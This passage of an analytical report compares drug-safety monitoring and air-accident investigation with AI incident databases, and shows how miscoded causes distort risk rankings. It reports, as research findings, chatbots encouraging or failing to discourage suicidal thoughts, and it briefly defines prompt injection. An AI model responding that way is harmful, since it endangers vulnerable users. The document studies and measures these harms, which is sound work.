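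Regulators have millions of reports, so they use disproportionality analysis to choose which series to read. It compares how often an event appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all the others. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the common measures. The simplest begins with a table of four counts, shown here with invented numbers.

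| | Reports of the suspected event | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect drug | a = 10 | b = 990 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 |

The reporting odds ratio is:

ROR = (a/c) / (b/d) = ad/bc

Here the ratio is (10 × 99,000) / (990 × 1,000) = 1. The event makes up 1% of the reports about the suspect drug and 1% of the reports about other drugs, so it is not reported unusually often for the suspect drug.

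Now suppose that a television programme links the drug to the event, and 40 more people report that pair. The harm has not changed, but with a = 50 the ratio is now (50 × 99,000) / (990 × 1,000) = 5. Analysts commonly flag a pair when it has at least three reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1. The interval here runs from about 3.7 to 6.7, so they would flag this pair. Seven extra reports would have been enough.

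The effect of publicity on the ratio depends on what people report as well as how many of them report. If a scare made people report every event for the drug five times as often, a would be 50 and b would be 4,950, and the ratio would still be 1. If the publicity instead doubled reports of the event for other drugs, c would be 2,000 and the ratio would fall to 0.5. A real problem with the suspect drug could then go unnoticed, which Cutroneo and colleagues call masking.

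The ratio does not measure risk, because the table leaves out people who took the drug and came to no harm. It also depends on which other drugs are in the database. Cutroneo and colleagues describe disproportionality analysis as a first screening step, after which someone has to read the cases and look for other explanations. Researchers often draw stronger conclusions than a screening step supports. The review cites a check of 100 randomly chosen studies, many of which overstated the strength of causal links, gave clinical advice or compared the safety of different drugs.

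### Notoriety bias

The European Medicines Agency calls a rise in reports after public communication about a side effect, such as a letter to doctors, a lawsuit or news coverage, "stimulated reporting". Companies must process these reports like any others, which is sensible because a person who reports after watching the news may be right. When the extra reports distort a disproportionality analysis, researchers call the distortion notoriety bias.

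In *Effect of Date of Drug Marketing on Disproportionality Measures in Pharmacovigilance*, Pariente, Daveluy and colleagues (2009) studied British reports of suicide among people taking a common class of antidepressants. Warnings about suicide resurfaced in early 2003 and culminated in a television programme. In the following months, the newest drug, escitalopram, had a much higher proportion of suicide reports than the others.

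A newer drug can look worse simply because it has fewer old reports to dilute the ones prompted by publicity. Suppose an older drug has 10,000 reports, 100 of them about suicide, and a new drug has 100 reports, one of them about suicide. After the programme, each gets 200 more reports, 20 of them about suicide. Suicide now makes up 1.2% of reports about the older drug and 7% of those about the new one, although both started at 1% and received the same new reports.

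Lawsuits can have a similar effect. Lawyers had submitted a substantial proportion of the FDA reports used in *Identifying High‐Risk Medications for Drug‐Induced Dystonia*, a study of drugs that may cause involuntary muscle contractions. The researchers warn that this may have inflated the odds ratios for some drugs.

### Eltroxin in New Zealand

In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, changed the inactive ingredients but not the hormone. About 70,000 New Zealanders took it. Before October 2007, the national monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the hormone, according to bpac, a New Zealand organisation that advises doctors on prescribing. By August 4, 2008, it had received 462 about the new tablets. Of these, 43 arrived before mid-June, when the media began to cover patients' complaints, and 419 arrived in the roughly seven weeks that followed. The total eventually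 passed 1,400.

In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared the symptoms reported in the month before and the month after each of three television news stories.

| Story | Median reports a day before | Median reports a day after | Change in symptoms named on television |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 13.5 | Rose more than reports overall |
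| Second | 6 | 18.5 | The only symptoms that rose significantly |
| Third | 12 | 15.5 (not a significant rise) | One of two rose significantly |

After the news coverage, therefore, both the number of people reporting and what they reported changed. This is the closest drug monitoring has come to measuring how the content of news affects the content of a record. But the study had no comparison group, and the broadcast may have helped some viewers recognise a symptom they already had.

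New Zealand had a similar episode in 2018, when patients switched to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* found an average of six reports a month before any coverage, 25.5 after print stories and about 79 in the four months with television stories. The monthly figures varied widely, so the size of the television effect is uncertain.

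Several researchers attributed the Eltroxin reports to distrust and to anxiety that the media had provoked. Dew and colleagues disagree. They argue that because people normally report so few side effects, the coverage may have prompted patients to report real reactions that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. They call this "enhanced pharmacovigilance".

An episode in Israel gives their argument some support. After the makers changed Eltroxin there in February 2011, health professionals soon began hearing of problems, mostly signs of too much or too little thyroid hormone. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, nobody had told them about the change, so they did not blame the new tablets, and only some of the events reached the health ministry. Failing to announce a change can evidently hide a suspected cause, just as publicity can exaggerate one. But the reports cannot show how much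 of the rise in New Zealand was real, because a patient with a true reaction and a patient with an unrelated headache might send in the same form.

### Levothyrox in France

The same thing happened on a larger scale in France, which had better outside data. In March 2017 a new formula of Levothyrox, which contains the same hormone as Eltroxin, replaced the old one. The new tablets contained mannitol and citric acid instead of lactose. According to the French medicines agency, ANSM (2018), patients reported in large numbers through a health ministry website from August. ANSM's *Point d’actualité sur le Levothyrox et les autres médicaments* lists 14,633 reports at the regional centres by mid-September, equal to 0.6% of the 2.6 million patients on the new formula.

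French patients reported about 32,000 side effects in 2017, or 42% of all those collected that year, and most were from the new Levothyrox, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. At the centre in Nice, 1,372 of the 1,544 patient reports that researchers reviewed were about Levothyrox. *Patient involvement in pharmacovigilance* found a peak in patients' reports but no matching one in health professionals' reports.

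One possible explanation was that the new tablets delivered the wrong amount of hormone, which doctors could check with a thyroid test. But 67% of the reports concerned patients whose test was normal, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. ANSM investigated 19 deaths and established no link to the new formula. It also examined 79 cases involving suicidal thoughts, but the data were too incomplete to establish a link. Under the WHO-UMC system, those cases would be "unassessable" unless more information came in.

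National health records gave the most useful evidence, because they covered patients whether or not they had reported anything. ANSM found no specific rise in hospital stays, deaths or sick leave of a week or more among people who switched. Medical consultations did rise, by 2%, but mainly during the public controversy between August and October 2017, whatever date the patient had started the new tablets. If the tablets had caused the extra visits, the timing should have depended on when each patient switched.

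This makes a large wave of serious harm very unlikely, but it doesn't show that every patient who felt ill was mistaken. In July 2018 ANSM concluded that the side effects resembled those of the old formula, but that patients had reported them with a "totally unexpected" frequency, which it could not explain. Reports had fallen sharply since October 2017, and ANSM thought this was partly because patients could now get other brands. That explanation fits both a real intolerance of the new tablets and a loss of trust in them. Investigators had by then reviewed another 14,101 cases, and Le Quotidien du Médecin quoted them admitting that they could learn no more about the question from reports, even in very large numbers.

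### How often publicity distorts the data

Eltroxin and Levothyrox are famous because they are extreme cases. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) looked for a rise in reports after FDA safety alerts on 100 drugs. For 43 of the drugs, they could also test a sham alert, a date five quarters before the real one on which nothing had happened. Reports rose in the six months after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, compared with the six months before. They rose by at least half after seven of each. On average, the alerts made no visible difference, although a few drugs showed a clear jump.

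Four of the five researchers worked for a company that analysed FDA reports commercially, so they had an interest in finding the data reliable. But *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* found a similar result for 31 drugs. After an FDA alert, reports rose for 11 drugs and fell or held steady for 20, while the reporting odds ratio rose for 14 and fell for 17.

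These results conflict with New Zealand's less than they first appear to. An FDA alert is often a technical notice that few patients see, whereas television news covered Eltroxin. Hoffman and colleagues also required at least 40 reports in the quarter before an alert, so a drug like Eltroxin, with 14 reports in its whole history, would not have qualified. Publicity probably matters most where a database has few earlier reports and the coverage reaches the people who file them. AI incident trackers fit this description fairly well because they are small and take most of their material from the news, but nobody has measured the effect of publicity on them.

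### What carries over to AI incidents

Policymakers already look to medicine as a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends considering how other sectors handle adverse events, and lists what a reporting system has to specify, including which events to report, what information to give, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. These specifications concern how reports are collected, and medicine's methods for judging causes carry over to AI incidents less evenly.

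The graded causality ratings used in drug safety monitoring also work for AI incidents. "Possible" describes the role of Binance's internal AI tool in the October theft better than "yes" or "no" would, because the attackers may have had other ways in. An "unassessable" category would also be useful, since many AI incidents are never investigated and coders without that option have to guess. Recording the reporter's words separately from the evaluator's judgment would help with slanted stories. These methods don't require technical access to an AI system, but their criteria would need to be rewritten for AI.

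Withdrawal and re-exposure rarely have a counterpart in AI incidents. A doctor can stop a drug and see whether a rash fades, but stopping a chatbot won't restore savings that someone has already lost to a scam. Exceptions include a user whose delusions ease after they give up a chatbot and return when they start again, though other things in that person's life may have changed too. Engineers can sometimes repeat a prompt to see whether the software makes the same mistake. A repeated mistake suggests that the system tends to give that wrong answer, but it doesn't show that the answer led to the harm. The developer may also have changed the model in the meantime.

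Disproportionality analysis would be possible in principle for AI incidents, with products in place of drugs and types of harm in place of side effects. But a tracker with 1,600 incidents would have only a handful for most pairs of product and harm, and many news stories don't identify the model or version involved. A chatbot released during a wave of publicity about a particular harm could also look unusually dangerous, for the same reason escitalopram did.

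The French investigators also knew roughly how many people took Levothyrox and could look up what happened to those who never complained. AI companies hold comparable records of who used their systems and how, but the people who run incident trackers rarely see them.

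## How aviation separates investigation from press accounts

Air accident investigators can collect evidence themselves, unlike drug regulators, who mostly judge causes from reports they cannot check. Aviation was also the model for the AIID. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), AIID founder Sean McGregor hoped developers would learn from a shared record of failures, as the aviation industry had.

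Aviation has two separate systems that people often confuse. In one, officials investigate accidents and determine their causes. In the other, pilots and other staff confidentially report mistakes and near misses, and usually nobody investigates further. An AI incident tracker is closer to the second system because it collects accounts that its staff have not verified, but its cause codes can look like findings from an official investigation.

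### Investigation under Annex 13

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules for formal investigations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains them. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. The airline's home country and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can take part through their own representatives.

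The sole purpose of an aviation investigation is to prevent accidents. Courts and regulators deal with blame and liability in separate proceedings. Investigators keep witness statements, cockpit recordings and medical information largely confidential, partly because people speak more freely when they don't expect their words to reach a prosecutor or a newspaper.

A major investigation has five main stages:

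1. Investigators secure the wreckage and the flight recorders, interview witnesses and test components.
2. Within about 30 days, they send the other countries a preliminary report on the facts so far.
3. They analyse the evidence and draft a final report.
4. The other countries normally have 60 days to comment on the draft. Investigators then amend it or, if a country wishes, attach its comments.
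5. They publish the final report, with separate parts for facts, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations.

Investigators should publish the final report within 12 months where possible. Otherwise, they should publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident (James, 2026, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*). If important new evidence emerges, the country that led the investigation must reopen it.

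The final report separates facts from analysis, so a reader can accept the facts but dispute the analysis. This is much harder with a news story, where a reporter may describe and explain an event in the same sentence.

Annex 13 defines a cause as an action, omission, event or condition that led to the accident. A contributing factor is one of these whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. That definition is easier to satisfy than the but-for test that AIID editors use. For example, Binance's internal AI tool would be a contributing factor under Annex 13 if the October theft would have been less likely without it, even if the thieves could still have succeeded.

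### Confidential reports and what their numbers mean

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to spread such warnings between airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA's analysts can phone the person who filed a report for more details before they remove identifying information. In return for a prompt report, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. The waiver does not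 cover accidents or crimes.

NASA warns users that the reports are unverified and that their number does not show how common a problem is. Some people report more readily than others, for example because they want protection from a penalty. If reports of misread charts double in a year, the cause could be a confusing new chart, more flights or a campaign encouraging pilots to report. NASA treats the counts as a minimum because many events go unreported.

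The people who write to ASRS usually took part in the event. A pilot may leave out an embarrassing detail but can say what the instruments showed and what the crew expected to happen. The people who submit articles to the AIID have usually only read about the event, so calling them would not reveal what the chatbot's user was thinking.

### Probable cause and the four levels of HFACS

US law requires the NTSB to establish the cause or probable cause of the accidents it investigates. For a major accident, its board members vote on a short statement of the probable cause, usually followed by contributing factors, as they did for the Tempe crash. The law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which weakens one incentive to fight over the wording. Australian investigators list contributing factors without singling out a probable cause.

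To compare many accidents, researchers often use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for the US Navy and Marine Corps and published it in 2000. As Ezell and colleagues explain, HFACS classifies causes at four levels, from an organisation's processes down to the error of the person closest to the accident. The table applies these levels to the pharmacy case.

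| HFACS level | What it covers | Pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational influences | Resources, culture and processes | Pressure to shorten waiting times |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor oversight, unsafe plans and known problems that managers leave in place | Managers switched off the handover to a pharmacist |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The surroundings, the equipment and people's state of mind or health | The chatbot gave a wrong answer that the man trusted |
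| Unsafe acts | Errors and rule violations | The man took the painkiller |

HFACS lets a coder record both the managers' decision and the chatbot's role, which the MIT entity field does not. But its creators designed it for human operators, so the chatbot's answer counts as part of the man's surroundings and the only "unsafe act" is his own. This could make him look mainly to blame, even though he was the victim. Ezell and colleagues' scheme for AI agents avoids this problem by putting the agent's own errors in a separate category.

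### What investigators established about Air India flight 171

On June 12, 2025, a Boeing 787 bound for London crashed into a medical college seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, India. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The case shows how investigators and journalists handle a causal claim while evidence is still coming in, though AI had no known part in the crash.

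The main official account is the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025), which India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) released a month after the crash. The aircraft carried two recorders, each of which stored both flight data and cockpit sound. Searchers found the first on June 13, but it was too badly damaged to read by normal means. They found the second on June 16. Eight days later, investigators used an identical unit from the United States to recover about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of audio, which gave them this sequence:

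| Seconds after lift-off | Event |
|---|---|
| About 3 | The fuel switches for both engines go from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart, and the engines begin to lose power |
| 8 | An emergency turbine starts to supply hydraulic power |
| 13 | The switch for engine 1 returns to RUN |
| 17 | The switch for engine 2 returns to RUN |
| 26 | One of the pilots makes a mayday call |
| 32 | The recording stops |

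Both engines relit, but only the first had begun to recover.

Without the flight recorder, the wreckage would have misled investigators. They found both fuel switches at RUN, but the flight data showed that each had gone to CUTOFF and back. They found the thrust levers near idle, but the data showed that the levers had been at take-off power until impact.

They also found evidence against some other explanations. The flaps were in a normal take-off position, airport video showed no significant bird activity near the flight path, and fuel from the supply used to fill the aircraft passed its tests.

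The bureau did not explain why the switches changed position. A pilot has to pull each one out against a spring before moving it, which makes accidental movement less likely. In 2018, however, the FAA warned that some Boeing 737s had similar switches with the locking feature disengaged. Air India had not carried out the inspections the FAA suggested, because they were optional. The airline had replaced the unit containing the switches in 2019 and 2023 for reasons unrelated to the switches, and crews had reported no fault with them since 2023.

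In the most disputed passage, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The bureau paraphrased this cockpit exchange without identifying the speakers or publishing a transcript. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) later told Parliament that the preliminary report contained no conclusion.

### What newspapers inferred about the pilots

Within a week, several news organisations were treating the captain as a suspect. According to *Air India crash* (Godbole, 2025), some people assumed the captain had his hands free to move the fuel switches because he was monitoring while the first officer flew. Some reports and aviation experts speculated that he had cut off the fuel deliberately.

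The Wall Street Journal also cited people familiar with US officials' early assessment, who said the cockpit recording suggested that the captain had turned off the switches. National Herald's *AAIB urges restraint amid speculation on factors influencing AI171 crash* reports that the bureau's director-general responded with a signed appeal to the media and the public not to draw premature conclusions. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, also called recent reports "premature and speculative", even though her agency was assisting the investigation and the Journal's sources were describing an American assessment.

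Pilots' groups also objected, and the Federation of Indian Pilots sent legal notices to the Journal and Reuters. The federation's president, C.S. Randhawa, pointed out that neither the bureau nor the aviation minister had blamed pilot error, Newslaundry (2025) reported.

The newspapers' theory may still be correct. Ben Berman, a former senior NTSB official, thought the one-second gap between the two switch movements suggested a deliberate act. In January 2026, Bloomberg's sources said investigators were leaning towards that conclusion and had ruled out mechanical failure. But the public cannot check the recording or the unnamed officials' reasoning. Even proof that a pilot moved the switches would not show whether he did it on purpose.

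The captain's father asked the Supreme Court of India for an independent investigation. He alleged that the bureau had relied too much on the cockpit exchange and leaned towards pilot error while glossing over technical failures, according to News Arena India. This is a complaint about framing. The preliminary report assigns no blame, but it singles out one exchange from two hours of audio and omits the speakers' names and exact words. Leaving out the exchange would have hidden an important fact, but a transcript of those few seconds would have left readers less to guess about.

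In November 2025 the judges tried to reassure the father. One of them said that the preliminary report contained "no suggestion of fault", and the court dismissed the Journal's article as "nasty reporting", according to ThePrint. The judges also remarked that no one in India believed it was the pilot's fault, according to The Leaflet's *"No one can blame the pilot," notes SC*, but public opinion is not evidence about the cause. "No suggestion of fault" is a fair reading of the preliminary report, but the report draws no conclusions, so it cannot be used to clear the pilot or to blame him.

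### Where the inquiry stands

The bureau issued an interim statement on the first anniversary of the crash. In July 2026 it told the Supreme Court that it expected to have a draft final report in October, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026). The draft did not appear in October, and on November 18 the government's lawyer said the investigation was at its "fag end" and asked for another two to three weeks, which the court granted. *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages': Centre tells SC* (Mohanty, 2026) adds that the bureau had prepared a transcript of the cockpit recording and conducted a psychological autopsy, a study of a dead person's state of mind. As of early December, the bureau had not published a final report.

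The crash therefore has no officially established cause almost 18 months later. If it had been an AI incident, AIM would have stopped adding articles on June 16, 2025, the day searchers found the readable recorder. A coder who relied on the Journal's story, published a month later, could have chosen "human" and "intentional" under the MIT scheme. Those codes might turn out to be right, but a researcher could not tell from them that the evidence was an unnamed source's account of an early assessment.

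### Disputes over causes

A statement of probable cause can reduce the failure of a whole system to one person's error. In February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The NTSB named the captain's wrong response to a stall warning as the probable cause. All three board members reviewed the same investigation and agreed on that cause, but the chair, Deborah Hersman, also wanted to list fatigue as a contributing factor. The other two thought the evidence was too weak.

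Defenders of the practice can reply that the probable cause is only a small part of what investigators publish. The NTSB's report on the Colgan crash also covered fatigue, training and the airline's procedures, and in 2010 Congress ordered new rules on pilots' rest and training. This reply is sound for people who read the full report but weaker for someone who counts probable causes across hundreds of accidents, because the count leaves out most of what the investigators learned.

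HFACS does not reduce the cause to a single sentence, but its coders do not always agree. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested an Australian military version on air traffic control incidents and found it unreliable. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) replied with a review of published tests, most of which had found acceptable agreement. Wiegmann and Shappell had created HFACS, so they had a stake in the answer. Agreement also depends on the level of detail. Two coders who both choose "unsafe supervision" might still disagree about whether managers made a bad plan or failed to correct a known problem.

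Two official bodies can also reach different conclusions. After EgyptAir flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs but did not determine the reason for them. Egypt's aviation authority blamed a mechanical fault. Annex 13 lets countries record such disagreements but provides no method for settling them.

### Disputes over independence

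The father of the captain of the Air India flight also questioned the bureau's independence. The bureau belongs to the same ministry as the aviation regulator, whose own oversight could be one of the causes of a crash. Three officers from the regulator helped at the crash site. The American team included advisers from Boeing and General Electric, which made the engines, so companies with an interest in the result had access to evidence that the victims' families did not.

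Including these companies makes practical sense because few outsiders know the aircraft and its engines as well as their makers do. The bureau also argues that the investigation is international and that several countries have defined rights in it. That gives some protection, because American officials have little reason to shield an Indian airline and Indian officials have little reason to shield Boeing. The protection is weaker when a suggested cause, such as a deliberate act by a pilot, would embarrass neither country's institutions.

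Randhawa asked the ministry to add pilots, engineers and safety experts to the investigating team. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau had already listed experienced pilots, engineers and an aviation psychologist as advisers, but not as formal members of the team. One of the Supreme Court judges responded to the fear of blame by saying that the inquiry was meant only to clarify the cause and prevent a repeat, according to The Pioneer's *Deceased pilot of Ahmedabad plane crash not being blamed*. But a finding that a pilot cut off the fuel would damage his reputation whatever the inquiry's legal purpose.

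The secrecy of the cockpit recordings makes the dispute harder to resolve. The bureau says the law absolutely prohibits it from giving them to the public or to an outside committee. The petitioners reply that they cannot trust an investigation when no independent party can hear its central evidence. The rule protects pilots' privacy and encourages them to speak freely, but in this case it has left the public with a paraphrase and a series of leaks.

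### What AI trackers lack

AI incident trackers resemble ASRS in some ways and formal investigations in others, but they lack important parts of both.

| | Annex 13 investigation | ASRS | AI incident tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Recorders, wreckage, interviews and tests | First-hand accounts | News stories and other public documents |
| Power to obtain more | Legal powers over evidence and witnesses | Voluntary follow-up calls | Voluntary responses from companies |
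| Judgment about the cause | Investigators analyse the evidence | The reporter gives an opinion, which NASA does not verify | Editors and coders interpret the sources |
| Revision | A draft, outside comments and a duty to reopen the case for important new evidence | Little after NASA removes the names | Possible at the AIID, but no fixed review |

AI incidents are harder to investigate than air accidents mainly because less evidence is available. Airliners must carry recorders that can survive a crash, but an AI company may delete a conversation or change the model before anyone asks about a harm. Ezell and colleagues note that current AI incident databases usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, because companies share information voluntarily.

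The AIID has tried to address this by inviting developers and deployers to respond publicly to incidents. By March 2025 it had received responses to only 5.8% of the incidents added since the scheme began, according to Richards and colleagues. Companies have little to gain from volunteering details that a plaintiff could use against them. As a private database of public documents, the AIID cannot offer them the confidentiality and partial protection from penalties that ASRS can offer its reporters.

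A revision stage would be easier to add, since it requires no legal powers. Editors could mark a cause as provisional and set a date to review it. The Annex 13 process works partly because investigators are expected to follow a preliminary report with a final one. Editors are not expected to follow up on an early AIID record, so a reader cannot tell whether its account has held up under further review or has never been reviewed again.

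Investigating every AI incident as thoroughly as an airliner crash would be impractical. The AIID added 148 records between May and July 2026. The Air India investigation has five investigators and has lasted almost 18 months. If every new AIID record received the same treatment, about 890 investigations would be under way at any time, with some 4,400 investigators. Most AI incidents would need far less work. The NTSB likewise sends full teams to only a few of the aviation accidents it handles each year.

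Many AI incidents would also give investigators little to examine. Richards and colleagues found that incidents with no known developer or deployer mostly involved deepfakes. In those cases, investigators would not know which company to ask for records. Other harms build up across thousands of decisions and have no single place or date. Air accident investigators also specialise in one industry, whereas AI incidents occur in hospitals, courts, schools and banks, each with its own experts and confidentiality rules.

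A few thorough investigations could still be worth the cost. Richards and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Macrae, who used official reports and other public sources on the Tempe crash to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Most incidents in the AIID have no such official reports.

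## How wrong cause codes change risk priorities and evaluations

Most people who use AI incident records count them instead of reading them. A safety team with a limited budget might start with the cause that accounts for the most incidents. If coders keep making the same mistake about causes, the team can work on the wrong problem even if it counts the records correctly.

### A worked example

Suppose that thorough investigations of 100 incidents would attribute 30 to model faults, 50 to operators or deployment decisions, and 20 to misuse by users. Coders working only from news stories label 40% of the operator or deployment cases as model faults, as someone might in the pharmacy case after reading only the "rogue chatbot" story. They also label 10% of the model faults as misuse, perhaps because a company spokesperson blamed the user.

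These errors move 20 incidents from operator faults to model faults and three from model faults to misuse. In the table, precision is the share of incidents given a code that actually had that cause, and recall is the share of incidents with that cause that received the code.

| Cause | True number | Recorded number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fault | 30 | 47 | 27 of 47 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
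| Operator or deployment fault | 50 | 30 | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| User misuse | 20 | 23 | 20 of 23 (87%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

Model faults now look like by far the biggest problem. The team would pay for more model testing, although half of the incidents came from how people set up and ran the systems.

If the team knows the coders' error rates, it can calculate the true counts from the recorded ones. Coders recognise only 60% of operator faults, so the 30 they recorded imply a true number of 30 / 0.6 = 50. The other 20 operator faults are among the 47 recorded model faults, so only 27 of those are actual model faults. These 27 are the 90% of model faults that coders labelled correctly, so the true number is 27 / 0.9 = 30. The remaining three model faults are among the 23 incidents recorded as misuse, so the true number of misuse incidents is 20.

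Precision and recall give the same answer:

true number = recorded number × precision / recall

For model faults, this is 47 × (27/47) / 0.9 = 30.

The correction depends on the error rates. If the team believed that coders mislabel only 20% of operator faults, it would calculate about 44 model faults and 38 operator faults, and would still have the wrong priority. Operator faults come first only when the error rate is above about 26%. To estimate the rate, the team could check the codes of incidents that investigators have traced to operators. If coders had mislabelled 20 out of 50, the true rate would plausibly lie between 28% and 54%, so operator faults would still come first. With 10 out of 25, the range would be 23% to 59%, and the order would be uncertain.

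A precision figure also goes out of date when the mix of causes changes. If the next 100 incidents consisted of 60 model faults, 20 operator faults and 20 cases of misuse, the precision of the model code would rise from 57% to 87%, even if coders miscoded each cause at the same rate as before.

### Correcting a real ranking

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, publishes a top ten for applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), who both help lead the OWASP project, compared the list's expert ranking with 6,639 incidents in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, correcting the incident counts for precision and recall. Their categories are types of security risk, not causes, but miscoding distorts the counts in the same way.

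Three language models sorted the incidents, and human reviewers checked samples. Precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a model ignore its instructions. It was 13% for weaknesses in the numerical indexes that some applications use to look up documents, so about seven in eight incidents with that label were misclassified.

Even after correction, the incident-based ranking of the risks differed greatly from the expert vote. The weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. Misinformation ranked second by incidents but 13th in the expert vote, while prompt injection ranked 12th by incidents but first in the vote. Lambros and Wilson suggest that defences stop many prompt injections before they become public incidents. The 2026 list weights the expert vote at 75% and the incidents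 at 25%.

The high rank of misinformation needs particular caution. It depends on 342 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, mostly written like news summaries, but all 323 hand checks made specifically to measure precision used entries from software vulnerability databases. The correction is therefore weakest for incidents that came from the press. Reviewers also struggled to separate misinformation from two neighbouring categories, because a political deepfake can mislead, be malicious and bypass a content filter at once.

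As in the MIT pilot, the reviewers had only the written descriptions, so they could not catch a wrong explanation in the text itself.

### When a rising count means rising harm

The number of recorded incidents depends on exposure (the amount of use that gives a harm the opportunity to occur), the harm per use and the share of harms that reach the database. Doubling any one of these doubles the count:

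| Scenario | Uses | Harms per million uses | Total harms | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Reporting doubles | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Use doubles | 20 million | 100 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| The system becomes twice as harmful | 10 million | 200 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |

If publicity makes people report more readily, as it did with Eltroxin, a chart of report counts would look the same as if harm had doubled.

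A database that underreports harms can still show their trend accurately. If it captures 1% of harms every year, its totals are far too low, but a 50% rise in harm still appears as a 50% rise in records. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this and specify that the measurement method must stay the same. The share of harms that become records must also stay the same each year.

Stable coding errors, by contrast, can create false trends because they move incidents between categories. Suppose that operator faults in the earlier example double from 50 to 100, while model faults and misuse stay the same. With unchanged error rates, coders would record 67 model faults instead of 47, and the chart would show a 43% rise in model faults that had not occurred.

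### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tested a way to separate harm from exposure by comparing 2024 with 2025. They looked at conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They defined harm as the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or behaviour, or failing to discourage them.

They searched two incident databases before making their own estimates from other data. For the AIID, a language model found matching records and estimated how many harms each one covered.

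| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 |
| Harms in those records | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |

A plot of the AIID harm counts would show an increase of at least 5,000-fold, almost all of it from two composite narratives. One is based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. Both describe a widespread problem, but neither is a single event comparable with the two suicides recorded for 2024. The other ten matches from 2025 were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests,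 and a warning from the American Psychological Association.

The AIM figures shrank for similar reasons. After the researchers removed composite narratives and duplicates, the eight matches for 2024 fell to one case and the 77 for 2025 fell to three. Better software would not completely solve the counting problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count harm that one model causes across many people as an open question.

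For their own estimates, Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to all chatbots and combined it with estimates of how many Americans used them. They used OpenAI's published tests to estimate that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

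On these estimates, harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.56, of its 2024 level. The paper prints the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, which would mean the chatbots had become more dangerous per conversation. Its stated result of 0.55 and its conclusion fit the correct fraction.

The researchers classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful. They give this classification a probability of about 59%, no clear classification 32%, and a trend worsening on both measures 10%. The total number of harmful responses still rose by an estimated 1.6 million.

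The improvement per conversation depends entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models, because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable responses. OpenAI has an interest in showing progress. It also tested the models on especially difficult conversations, so the results probably overstate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. If the overstatement was the same in both years, it would not affect the trend. The assumption that other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT is harder to defend, since ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years.

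### Intentional harm in the MIT tracker

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of the incidents in its tracker have the code "intentional". Malicious actors are the largest risk category, mostly because of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is to generate deepfake videos.

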